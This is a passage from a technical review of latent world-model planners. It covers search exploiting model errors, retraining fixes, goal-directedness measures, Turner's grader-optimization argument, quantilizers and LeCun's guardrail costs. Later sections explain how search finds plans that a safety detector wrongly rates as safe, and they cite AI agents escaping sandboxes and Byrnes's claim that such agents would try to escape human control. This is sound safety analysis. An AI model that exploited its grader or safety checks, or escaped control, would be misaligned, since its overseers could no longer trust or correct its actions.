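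Some planners that rarely lost a solved problem did worse with the check. CEM's success on Push-T fell from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM and from 92% to 88% with DINO-WM. On PointMaze it fell from 100% to 92%, and MPPI's success in the two-room task fell from 86% to 80%. Some of these drops amount to only a few problems, but none of the planners with a low adversarial rate improved significantly under the standard settings.

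The losses on Push-T and PointMaze probably occur because the order of the actions matters there. A disc that reaches the T-shaped block early in a sequence pushes it farther than one that reaches it late, even if the moves add up to the same total. In PointMaze, the actions are forces, so an early push carries the ball farther than a late one. The penalty can therefore fall on good plans. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and leaving planners unchanged if their rate is low. Across 14 settings, the rank correlation between this rate and the gain from the check was 0.85.

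### Retraining the model

Retraining takes longer than adding a penalty, but it can change the model's predictions. Agrawal and colleagues tested two ways of fine-tuning DINO-WM for gradient-descent planning.

Online world modeling trains the model on the results of actions chosen by the planner. The planner searches for actions that lead from the first state of a recorded trajectory to the last. The simulator then executes these actions, and the model trains on the resulting states. This method adapts DAgger, which retrains a policy on the states it reaches, with an expert supplying the correct actions. Online world modeling replaces the expert with the simulator, which supplies the correct outcomes.

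Adversarial world modeling uses only the existing recordings. For each recorded step, it looks for a small change to the latent state and the action that makes the prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \max_{|\delta_z| \le \varepsilon_z,\; |\delta_a| \le \varepsilon_a} \lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 \right]$$

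The limits $\varepsilon_z$ and $\varepsilon_a$ apply to each number separately. Finding the worst change exactly would take many steps, so Agrawal and colleagues take one gradient step in the direction that increases the error and cut off anything beyond the limits. This doubles the number of gradient computations in training. Using two or three steps gave no consistent improvement.

The method makes the model's predictions less sensitive to tiny changes in its inputs, which removes many of the false local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. It adds no information about the dynamics because its training targets are slightly wrong. A changed action would really lead to a slightly different state.

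The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials, with replanning. Agrawal and colleagues did not use online world modeling on Reacher.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After online world modeling | After adversarial world modeling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

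After adversarial training, gradient descent matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of its planning time. The fine-tuning helped LeWorldModel less, with gradient descent improving from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

The main drawback is training time. One pass through the PointMaze data took two hours on a single B200 graphics card, and the larger Push-T dataset required eight cards. The limits also need some tuning. Large changes to the latent state lowered success, perhaps because the changed state no longer represented the same scene.

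*Action-Consequence Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, searches near recorded actions for alternatives that make the prediction match the recorded outcome better, whereas adversarial world modeling looks for changes that make the prediction worse. A planner would wrongly choose these better-matching alternatives, so if their average error is lower than that of the recorded actions, training adds the difference to the loss. With LeWorldModel, this raised CEM's success from 59% to 65% on Cube and from 67% to 72% on Reacher. In a stricter version of the two-room task, it raised success from 82% to 96% for a model that already had an inverse-dynamics loss.

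*FICReg* proposes using an inverse-dynamics network during training rather than during the search. The network learns from real transitions and then stays fixed while it checks whether the predictor's outputs are consistent with the actions. This would add no computation at planning time, but the developer has to train the predictor with the new loss.

### Why data from the planner's own attempts did not help

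Online world modeling failed on Push-T and Wall, which is surprising because it seems like the obvious remedy for a planner that leaves its training data. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a lack of data was not the main cause of the gap between predicted and realized cost. They plotted the predicted cost for many combinations of actions on Push-T and found that the surface was about as rough after online training as before, but much smoother after adversarial training. Gradient descent depends on how the prediction changes between neighboring action sequences, and a new trajectory corrects the model for only one sequence.

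Retraining the model also changes which plans the search finds. Suppose the model badly underestimates the cost of ten different plans, and the search finds the worst of them. Training on that plan's real outcome leaves the other nine errors, and the next search can find one of those. Repeating the process may eventually remove them all, but Agrawal and colleagues made only one training pass, on 500 to 6,000 new trajectories. Much more data, or better-chosen data, might therefore still help.

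Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of data matters. They started with models trained on 5% of the usual data for Reacher and Cube, then collected two sets of additional steps in the simulator. The first set used actions that the model wrongly preferred to the recorded ones. The second started from the same states but changed the recorded actions by the same amount in random directions. Models trained on the first set planned better. This fits the regret bound of You and colleagues, which depends on the model's errors on the plans that the planner considers.

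Correcting the labels on Wall changed what the model learned from the data, whereas online world modeling mainly changed which actions the data covered. The gain from corrected labels therefore need not contradict the conclusion that data was not the problem. The labeling mistake biased all the predictions in the same direction. More trajectories would not remove this error if their positions contained the same mistake, and a smoother model could still predict only half the real movement.

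The two studies also used different planners. Tian and colleagues executed a whole CEM plan, while Agrawal and colleagues used gradient descent and replanned up to ten times, so the agent could correct an overshoot at the next step. That agent reached 80% on Wall before any repair, so fewer failures could have come from the labeling mistake. Adversarial training then raised its success rate to 96% without corrected labels, but because the agent could replan, that figure doesn't show how well a single plan would work. Neither study tested the other's repair on its own planner, so it is unclear how much adversarial training would help a long CEM search.

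### Replanning

How well replanning corrects a model error depends partly on how much of each plan the agent executes. For example, if the goal is 2 units to the right, a planner using the model that halves every movement chooses a total movement of 4. If the agent executes all of it, the dot ends up 2 units past the goal. The next plan takes it back to the start, and it can go back and forth forever. If the agent executes only the first quarter of each plan, the dot moves 1 unit, then 0.5, then 0.25, and approaches the goal even though the model never improves. However, the agent must then run a new search after every short movement.

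Tian and colleagues measured success with and without replanning, using each benchmark's standard replanning procedure. On Wall, that procedure stops each search after ten rounds, and they counted success after two plans. On Cube, the agent also executes two plans.

| Task and planner | Single plan after 30 rounds | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, CEM | 39% | 88% |
| Wall, CEM with round-trip check | 76% | 89% |
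| Cube, CEM | 64% | 70% |
| Cube, CEM with round-trip check | 79% | 81% |

With replanning, the check makes almost no difference to the final success rate on Wall. But the increase from 39% to 88% comes partly from replanning and partly from the shorter search that the standard procedure also uses. CEM's first ten-round plan solved 54% of the problems, so the shorter search accounts for about 15 points of the increase and the second plan for the other 34. With the check, the first plan solved 66%, so the agent needed fewer attempts to reach nearly the same final rate.

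A second plan helped much less on Cube, possibly because mistakes there are harder to undo. A dot that stops in the wrong place can start moving again, but a robot arm that drops the cube far from its target has to find it and pick it up before continuing. On a real robot, a bad first plan may also break something, and a success rate that counts only the final result would not include the damage.

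A repair that helps when the agent executes a single plan can lower success when the agent replans. The inverse-dynamics penalty on single actions raised success on Wall from 39% to 64% without replanning, but lowered it from 88% to 76% with replanning. A developer should test a repair under the procedure the agent will use, and also execute some single plans to see how much the agent relies on replanning to recover from errors.

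Replanning can't correct an error that keeps the agent from moving. *Stuck in Place* (2026) describes this failure in gradient-based planners with warm starts. If a model error makes the planner choose an action that leaves the agent where it is, the next image is the same as the last one. The search then starts from the same plan, uses the same model and returns the same action. The paper proposes fine-tuning on one round of the planner's own executions and adding a mechanism that breaks this loop. During each episode, a memory records how real transitions differed from the predictions and corrects later predictions near the same states. The planner also restarts its search from random actions so that it doesn't keep returning to the failed plan.

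## What goal the planner pursues, and how well

A latent planner is explicitly programmed to minimize predicted cost. Reaching states with low realized cost, or completing the designer's task, may describe the agent's goal just as well. If the world model is accurate and the cost ranks outcomes correctly, the same plans serve all three goals. An observer can tell the goals apart only when one of these conditions fails, by checking which goal still predicts what the agent does.

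A planner with a wrong model is good at lowering the predicted cost but bad at the other two goals. A planner with an accurate model and a misspecified cost competently pursues the wrong goal, as when the robot hand reached its target and left the cup behind. A better model makes the first planner more useful, but it makes the second pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

### Moving the goal, blocking the path and searching longer

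Three changes to a task help to tell these failures apart.

| Change | With a wrong model | With a misspecified cost |
|---|---|---|
| The goal moves | The agent heads for the new goal and misses it | The agent reaches the new low-cost state without doing the task |
| An obstacle blocks the path | The agent tries a route that works only in the model | The agent stays at the obstacle if the cost is low there |
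| The search runs longer | Predicted cost falls, but realized cost may rise | Both costs fall or level off, and the task remains undone |

Moving the goal is weak evidence by itself, because the agent would change course under all three candidate goals. The pattern of misses is more informative. With the model that halves every movement, the dot goes twice as far as it should, whatever the goal's direction. But a misspecified cost may cause trouble only for some goals. In Singh's two-room task, for example, it misled the agent mainly when the goal was far away.

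The planner's behavior when its path is blocked gives clearer evidence of which goal it pursues. In the version of Wall with two doors, most failures ended with the agent pressed against the wall opposite the goal. We would expect this if the planner were trying to match the goal image rather than reach the goal's location, but a short planning horizon can produce the same behavior.

Running the search longer is the best way to tell whether a planner failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it searched too weakly. On Wall, success fell from 56% to 39% as the search continued, and of the three goals, only low predicted cost explains the drop. If success instead rises with more search, the original search was too weak, and the failure is poor evidence about the planner's goal.

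### Comparing a goal with a reflex

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same actions. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

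$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moved through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the agent descriptions, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. Under the device descriptions, each move depended on the type of cell ahead and the previous move. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds strongly favored a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 for an agent. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds for an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which outweighed the detours,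 so even incompetent pursuit of a goal can be strong evidence of that goal.

The same calculation can compare two goals. Suppose that one of four moves is best at each step, and that the observer considers every error rate equally likely beforehand. If $T^+$ of $T$ moves are the best ones for a goal, that goal gives the sequence the probability

$$\frac{1}{T+1} \binom{T}{T^+}^{-1} \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T - T^+}$$

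Suppose a dot pushes against the wall opposite its goal ten times in a row. If its objective is to get through the door, none of these moves is the best one, and the probability of the ten moves is $3^{-10}/11$. If its objective is to minimize its straight-line distance to the goal, all ten are best, because any other move increases that distance, and the probability is $1/11$, which is 59,049 times higher.

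The result depends on which goals the observer considers and whether the observer allows the goal to change. An observer who considered only the door would have had to conclude that they were watching either a very clumsy agent or a device. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description did much worse than the device description with a single fixed goal, but much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to switch. A planner that works through several subgoal images could likewise look aimless to an observer who has only the last image.

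### Whether the behavior adapts

A system can also reach an outcome by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A comparison based only on what the system does could wrongly classify the rock as an agent trying to stop the water. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

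Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what we include in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat a policy trained by reinforcement learning the same way. It usually doesn't adapt once its weights are fixed, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

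A latent planner falls between these cases. If the designer supplies a new goal image, the next search returns different actions without retraining. But if the robot's motors begin to move it half as far per command, a planner with a fixed model still predicts the old movement and chooses the same first plan. If the motors stay the same and the designer edits the model to predict half the movement, the plan changes. The search depends on predicted consequences, and replanning only gives it a new starting point.

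Correcting the mislabeled positions in the Wall data and retraining the model improved the plans without any change to the search or the cost formula. The planner and the process that trains its model, taken together, therefore adapt to how actions really work. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this larger system is better described as pursuing the task than the planner alone.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

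These tests give a probability or a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts an agent's decisions compared with random guessing. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m} \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi^{m}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

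$D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the agent makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, the set $\Pi_U$ includes the most random policy that achieves it. The measure is the score of the policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the real decisions, minus the score of a uniform guess. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

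In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its directedness towards the cheese is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the maximum directedness for two options, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The measure doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, and it is zero if the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility.

Now suppose that a planner chooses among four plans, exactly one of which does the task. It picks that plan with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability $(1-p)/3$. The best model policy has the same probabilities, so the directedness towards the task is

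$$\ln 4 + p \ln p + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{3}$$

This is 0.22 nats when $p$ is 0.56 and 0.05 nats when $p$ is 0.39. If the planner always picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, its directedness towards predicted cost is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats in both cases. The table compares four such planners. Each utility function gives 1 to the best plan by its own standard and 0 to the other three.

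| Planner | Towards predicted cost | Towards realized cost | Towards the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, correct cost | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Wrong model, right plan 56% of the time | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wrong model, right plan 39% of the time | 1.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accurate model, misspecified cost, never the right plan | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The last score belongs to a planner that never does the task, yet it is higher than that of a planner that does it 56% of the time, because MEG measures predictability. An observer who knows that the planner avoids the right plan can rule out one option in four, which gives a score of $\ln 4 - \ln 3 \approx 0.29$ nats. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could count a policy as negatively directed when it does worse than chance, which would change the score to −0.29.

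The probabilities 0.56 and 0.39 match the success rates on Wall, but the scores do not apply there. With four plans, random choice is right 25% of the time, so 39% is weak evidence that the planner pursues the task. On Wall, where a plan has to go through a door, a random plan succeeds much less often than that. If one plan in 100 were right, the same probabilities would give 1.90 and 1.13 nats, out of a possible 4.61. The longer search would still make the planner less directed towards the task, but the planner would be easy to distinguish from a random one.

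The constant score of 1.39 in the first column is a nontrivial result because the cost formula was in the program before anyone observed the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions if the observer may choose the utility function freely. Predicted cost is a function of the planned actions, so a high score towards it could be trivial if the formula had been chosen to fit the behavior. A real search also falls short of the maximum whenever it misses a lower-cost plan, as CEM often did on Push-T.

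Easy tasks lower the score even for a perfect policy. In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four, and the optimal policy's directedness towards the reward fell because more policies would have done well by accident. When they instead scored the policy against the goal that best fit its behavior, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest squares of the region and a narrower goal explained this better. A loose success threshold similarly makes a planner's success weaker evidence that it pursues the task, since more policies would meet the threshold by accident.

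The measure applies only to the situations in which the observer tests the policy. If every test begins with the cup in the robot's hand, the goals of moving the hand and moving the cup predict the same actions and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could distinguish true goals from spurious ones. They have tried the measure only on small problems, and computing it may be intractable for large ones.

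### Horizon, detours and preparatory steps

A planner may fail to prepare for a task even when its cost correctly identifies the finished result. For example, if a cup blocks a drawer, the cup must be moved before the drawer can be opened. Moving the cup makes the scene look no more like an image of an open drawer, so it helps lower the predicted cost only if the rollout also includes opening the drawer. With a shorter horizon, the planner in effect pursues the state most like the goal image that it can reach within a few steps, rather than the open drawer.

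In V-JEPA 2-AC, a person makes up for this by choosing a sequence of goal images. For pick-and-place, the one-step planner works for four steps towards an image of the object in the gripper, then ten towards one of the object near its destination, then four towards one of the object in place. The person has therefore already decided that the robot must grasp the object before carrying it. The planner switches images automatically after the set number of steps, so after a failed grasp it would move an empty gripper for the next ten steps towards an image it cannot fully match.

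*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested preparatory steps on a real robot arm. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer blocked by a cup. In another, it had to take a cube out of a closed drawer. Stacking cups served as a short task for comparison. Each planner received only image goals and had the same amount of practice. The table gives successes in 20 trials.

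| Planner | Stack cups | Blocked drawer | Object in drawer | Insert peg, weaker arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 13 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| HWM | 14 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| H-JEPA | 14 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metro-WM | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| RS-JEPA before practice | 13 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| RS-JEPA after practice | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

All the planners did about equally well on the short task, so basic control doesn't explain the differences on the drawers. V-JEPA 2-AC, which had no subgoals in these trials, stalled in front of the blocked drawer. HWM, which plans subgoals with a second, coarser world model, pulled the drawer against the cup. RS-JEPA, the planner from He and colleagues, moved the cup aside and then opened the drawer. RS-JEPA's lead over V-JEPA 2-AC on the drawers is convincing even with only 20 trials per task, but its lead over Metro-WM is less certain.

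RS-JEPA started from the same world model as HWM and received the same kind of goal image, but it took the detour. This suggests that HWM's goal was not to pull on the handle, though an observer might conclude that it was. He et al. also prove that a planner without subgoals can stall even with a perfect model, whenever no state within its horizon is closer to the goal than the current one. An observer could therefore see the same failure as incompetence or as pursuit of another goal, depending on how far ahead the observer looks.

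### Where the subgoals come from

RS-JEPA chooses its own subgoals. Its upper level uses a "self-model", a network that predicts where the lower-level planner will end up if it pursues a given subgoal. The upper level searches over short sequences of subgoals and selects one whose predicted end point is close to the final goal, with a penalty for uncertain predictions. The lower level then plans ordinary actions towards the first subgoal. For example, if a cup blocks the arm's path to a drawer and the subgoal is to have the drawer open, the self-model should predict that the drawer will stay closed.

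The self-model has to learn such shortfalls from experience. Its first training data come from demonstrations, which always reach their end points, so at first it predicts that the planner will reach every subgoal. Earlier subgoals then have no effect on the predicted end point, so they don't help the planner. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages, the hierarchy succeeded in 11.5% of trials before practice, almost the same as V-JEPA 2-AC's 11.6%. After five rounds of about 2,000 practice episodes each, it succeeded in 50.7%.

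When He and colleagues trained the self-model on outcomes imagined by the world model instead of executed ones, success was only 31.3%. The lower-level search favors actions whose results the world model overestimates, so the imagined outcomes made subgoals look easier to reach than they were, a form of model exploitation one level higher. Replacing the self-model with a coarser world model gave 27.4% success, even with the same practice. The lower-level planner reached 61.2% with subgoals taken from successful demonstrations, so the system's own subgoals were limiting its success.

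In theory, the planner's reach grows exponentially with the number of levels. If the lowest level plans $H$ steps ahead and each higher level plans $M$ subgoals, a planner with $K$ higher levels can reach goals up to $H M^K$ steps away. For $H = 5$, $M = 3$ and $K = 2$, this is 45 steps. The proof assumes a perfect world model and an exact search. In the LIBERO-Long trials, which used three subgoals per plan, each higher level multiplied the reach by about 1.9 instead of 3, because the lower levels sometimes missed their subgoals.

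The last column of the robot table reports a test similar to the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. For this column, the researchers halved the largest movement the lower level could make, then gave each planner two rounds of practice at inserting a peg. The arm worked as before, but the upper level's subgoals now had different effects because some were out of reach. RS-JEPA learned this from where its attempts ended. Metro-WM chooses subgoals from images of states the robot has visited, but some of those states may be too far away for the weakened planner to reach.

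A planner can also take its subgoals from demonstrations. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict how actions change the scene and another to predict where a demonstrator would go next. The second network learns from videos with no record of the actions. At test time it receives the current image and a task description, and proposes a latent state 15 or 25 moves ahead. CEM searches for actions that lead there, the robot executes them, and the process repeats. The planner needs no goal image and no search over subgoals.

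In simulated block-pushing, robot-arm and four-legged robot navigation tasks, FF-JEPA did better than planners given goal images when the goal was far away. It did about as well as a policy trained on the same demonstrations with action labels. In a task where a cup blocks a drawer, it could learn from a demonstration to move the cup first, even though moving the cup doesn't make the scene look more like an image of the open drawer.

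With this method, each short search still minimizes latent distance, but the sequence of subgoals follows what demonstrators usually did. If nothing blocked the drawer in any demonstration, the network would be unlikely to propose moving a cup out of the way. It can also propose states that no demonstrator would visit. Masip and colleagues warn that their simpler version predicts the average of the possible next states, which may be unreachable when there are several good routes. Their other version avoids averaging by proposing several alternatives, and the planner executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. However, this favors subgoals that the model wrongly predicts are easy to reach.

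### Turner's argument against optimizing evaluations

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents that search for the plan with the highest evaluation. Such an agent has one part that proposes plans and another that grades them. The grader makes mistakes, and a plan that exploits one can get a higher grade than any plan that does what the designers intended. The proposer therefore searches for plans that exploit these mistakes, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. Turner concluded that the agent is aligned with the grades rather than with what they were supposed to measure.

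Turner illustrated this with two children, one who values working hard and one who values plans that his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but the second child has a reason to look for anything that raises his mother's rating, including appeals to her irrelevant biases. The first child can make mistakes too, but he doesn't look for them. Turner thought the problem would arise even for goals as simple as planting flowers, because it comes from the search and not from the complexity of the goal. He objected to an unrestricted search for the highest grade, not to comparing a few plans and choosing the best.

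Critics gave several replies:

- Any useful agent must select its plans strongly for something. Training could give the first child slightly wrong values, and he would then pursue those just as hard. A fair comparison has to include the risk of instilling the wrong values.
- A grader doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its errors, and it could improve along with the agent.
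- An agent may use a grader without having the grade as its goal. Only an agent that represents its own grader, and plans to make it output a high number, has a motive to deceive it.

Latent planners are a simple test case because the search proposes plans, and the world model and cost act as the grader. On Wall, where the task was only to move a dot through a door, a longer search found plans with lower predicted costs but worse outcomes. This supports Turner's central claim. It also makes the third reply less reassuring, because CEM has no representation of its grader and no motive to deceive it. CEM found these plans just by keeping the ones with the lowest predicted costs.

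Other results support the second reply. CEM lost no solved problems on PointMaze, and few on Wall once the model had learned from corrected labels. A grader can therefore be good enough for a given task and search. It may not stay good enough in a longer search, since success on Wall fell when the search ran twice as long, even with the round-trip check. These searches are also far weaker than the agents Turner had in mind, which could study how their grader works.

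There is also evidence for the first reply. The Doom policy that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a learned model did not search for plans when it acted, but training had still selected it for behavior that exploited the model. Removing the explicit grader at test time moves the selection into training, where it can cause the same problem. Neither child in Turner's story corresponds to a planner with a misspecified cost and an accurate model. That planner's grades correctly predict the wrong quantity, so it has no prediction errors to exploit, and a more robust world model would not help.

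### Quantilizers

If strong selection causes the trouble, a planner could select less strongly. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer takes a base distribution $\gamma$ over plans, such as the plans a person might make, and a fraction $q$ (say, 0.1). It ranks the plans by predicted cost and picks one at random from the lowest-cost fraction $q$ of the distribution.

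This limits how much the search can favor any single plan. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any harm $h$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_\gamma[h]$$

The bound holds even if the designer does not know which plans are harmful, but it is useful only if harmful plans are rare in the base distribution.

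Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans. One is adversarial and has the lowest predicted cost, 50 are good and have the next-lowest costs, and 949 are useless.

| Fraction $q$ | Plans it picks from | Chance of a good plan | Chance of the adversarial plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

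An ordinary planner that kept the best of 300 random draws would pick the adversarial plan 26% of the time, and the best of 9,000 draws would almost always be adversarial. The quantilizer does much better with the right $q$, but the designer must choose $q$ without knowing how many plans are good. The risk also accumulates with replanning. With $q = 0.1$ and 50 independent decisions, the agent would have about a 40% chance of picking an adversarial plan at least once.

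Turner doubted that designers could find a suitable base distribution, and the planning experiments suggest that this is a serious difficulty. In the Wall tests, each round of CEM kept the lowest-cost tenth of its candidates, called the elites. An agent that executed a random elite from the first round would be close to a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. However, success on Wall peaked at round 11. If each refit reproduced the elites' distribution exactly, 11 rounds would correspond to a $q$ of one in 100 billion, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Random actions so rarely get the dot through the door that a useful search has to select very strongly from them.

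A learned policy or a set of demonstrations would be a better base distribution, because good plans are more common there. LEAP and Dream-MPC start from such proposals, but their gradient steps can produce plans that are very unlikely under the base distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

Quantilizing also does little about a misspecified cost. If plans that leave the cup behind are common in the base distribution and have lower predicted costs than plans that carry it, they fill the lowest-cost fraction, and the agent usually executes one of them. A larger $q$ includes more plans that carry the cup, but also more that do nothing useful.

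## Limiting a planner with safety costs

A planner's cost can include terms unrelated to its task, such as a high cost for any plan in which the robot hits a person. Yann LeCun argues that such guardrails would make planners easier to control than systems whose behavior comes only from training. Critics reply that nobody knows how to write the most important of these terms, and that a capable planner would find harmful plans that the terms fail to penalize. Researchers have tested a related idea on robots, using a learned filter to override dangerous actions. Most of these experiments involved preventing spills and toppled blocks.

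### LeCun's case for objective-driven AI

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent driven by an "intrinsic cost" module. The module takes the current state, or a state predicted by the world model, and returns a single number that measures the agent's discomfort. LeCun suggests that a robot's cost could rise when it is low on power, close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool, and fall when people nearby are happy. The module never learns, which is meant to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behavior. A second module, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost.

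LeCun now calls this approach "objective-driven AI". His Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, describes the aim as systems that are "steerable and safe". In a 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he proposed building AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, "subject to guardrails". He considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives one of his examples, a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

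He defended the idea again in Seoul on October 12, 2026. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports him saying that users can trick language models into ignoring their safety rules and that fine-tuning alone can hardly prevent this. He said an objective-driven system could instead check its safety constraints before each action. He conceded that this would not be simple to build, but considers it a solvable engineering problem. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the same event, quotes him as saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

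LeCun takes a similar view of recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. But those agents were built on language models, so the incidents are not evidence for or against guardrail costs.

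A practical advantage of the proposal is that a programmer can add a guardrail term without retraining the world model. The same term then applies to every task the planner receives.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Let $\hat C(a)$ be the predicted task cost of a plan $a$, and $\hat h(a)$ the harm that a detector expects from the plan's predicted states. A designer can use the detector as a penalty or as a hard constraint:

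$$\text{penalty:}\;\; \min_a \; \hat C(a) + \lambda\, \hat h(a) \qquad\qquad \text{constraint:}\;\; \min_a \; \hat C(a) \;\text{ subject to }\; \hat h(a) \le \tau$$

With a penalty, the planner can choose a plan with some estimated harm if the plan makes enough progress, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much progress is needed to offset each unit of harm. A constraint rules out every plan whose estimated harm is above the limit $\tau$, however much progress the plan makes.

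A program can calculate some kinds of harm directly, such as an arm moving too fast. Detecting others, such as spilled coffee, usually requires a network trained on labeled images.

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table. It can choose among four plans, and harm is measured as the chance of a spill. The cost table gives each plan's total with a penalty weight of 50, first using an accurate detector and then using one that was not trained on swinging cups and rates them as safe.

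| Plan | Task cost | Real chance of a spill | Total, accurate detector | Faulty detector's estimate | Total, faulty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry slowly | 6 | 1% | 6.5 | 1% | 6.5 |
| Carry fast | 3 | 20% | 13 | 20% | 13 |
| Swing the cup across | 1 | 90% | 46 | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| Stay still | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |

With the accurate detector, the planner carries the cup slowly. A weight of 10 would be too low, because the fast carry would then cost 5 and the slow one 6.1. A weight above 1,400 would be too high, because the robot would not move. A constraint with a 5% limit also leads to the slow carry, and a 0.5% limit keeps the robot still.

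With the faulty detector, no weight or limit makes the planner choose the slow carry. Swinging the cup has both a lower task cost and a lower estimated harm, so its total is lower than the slow carry's at any weight. Above a weight of 3,800, the planner stays still instead of swinging the cup. Any limit that allows the slow carry also allows the swing. The result would be the same with a perfect detector if the world model wrongly predicted that the cup stays upright.

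A detector can be very accurate and still fail in this way, because search favors plans whose cost the detector underestimates. Suppose the planner compares 9,000 plans, half of them dangerous, and the detector independently misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. A permitted plan picked at random would be dangerous about 0.1% of the time. But if the dangerous plans are all faster than the safe ones, the planner picks a dangerous plan whenever at least one gets past the detector, which happens 99% of the time.

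Gradient-based planning may make a guardrail detector's mistakes easier to exploit. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes every module in LeCun's architecture as differentiable. The planner can therefore follow the gradient of a guardrail term towards plans that are safer, but also towards plans that the detector wrongly scores as safer.

### Byrnes's reply

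The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to LeCun's paper in a 2023 post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that such an agent could in principle be controllable and kind, since some people's brains make them so. But LeCun's paper covers the intrinsic cost in a few sentences, and Byrnes argues that an agent built as they describe would probably try to escape human control.

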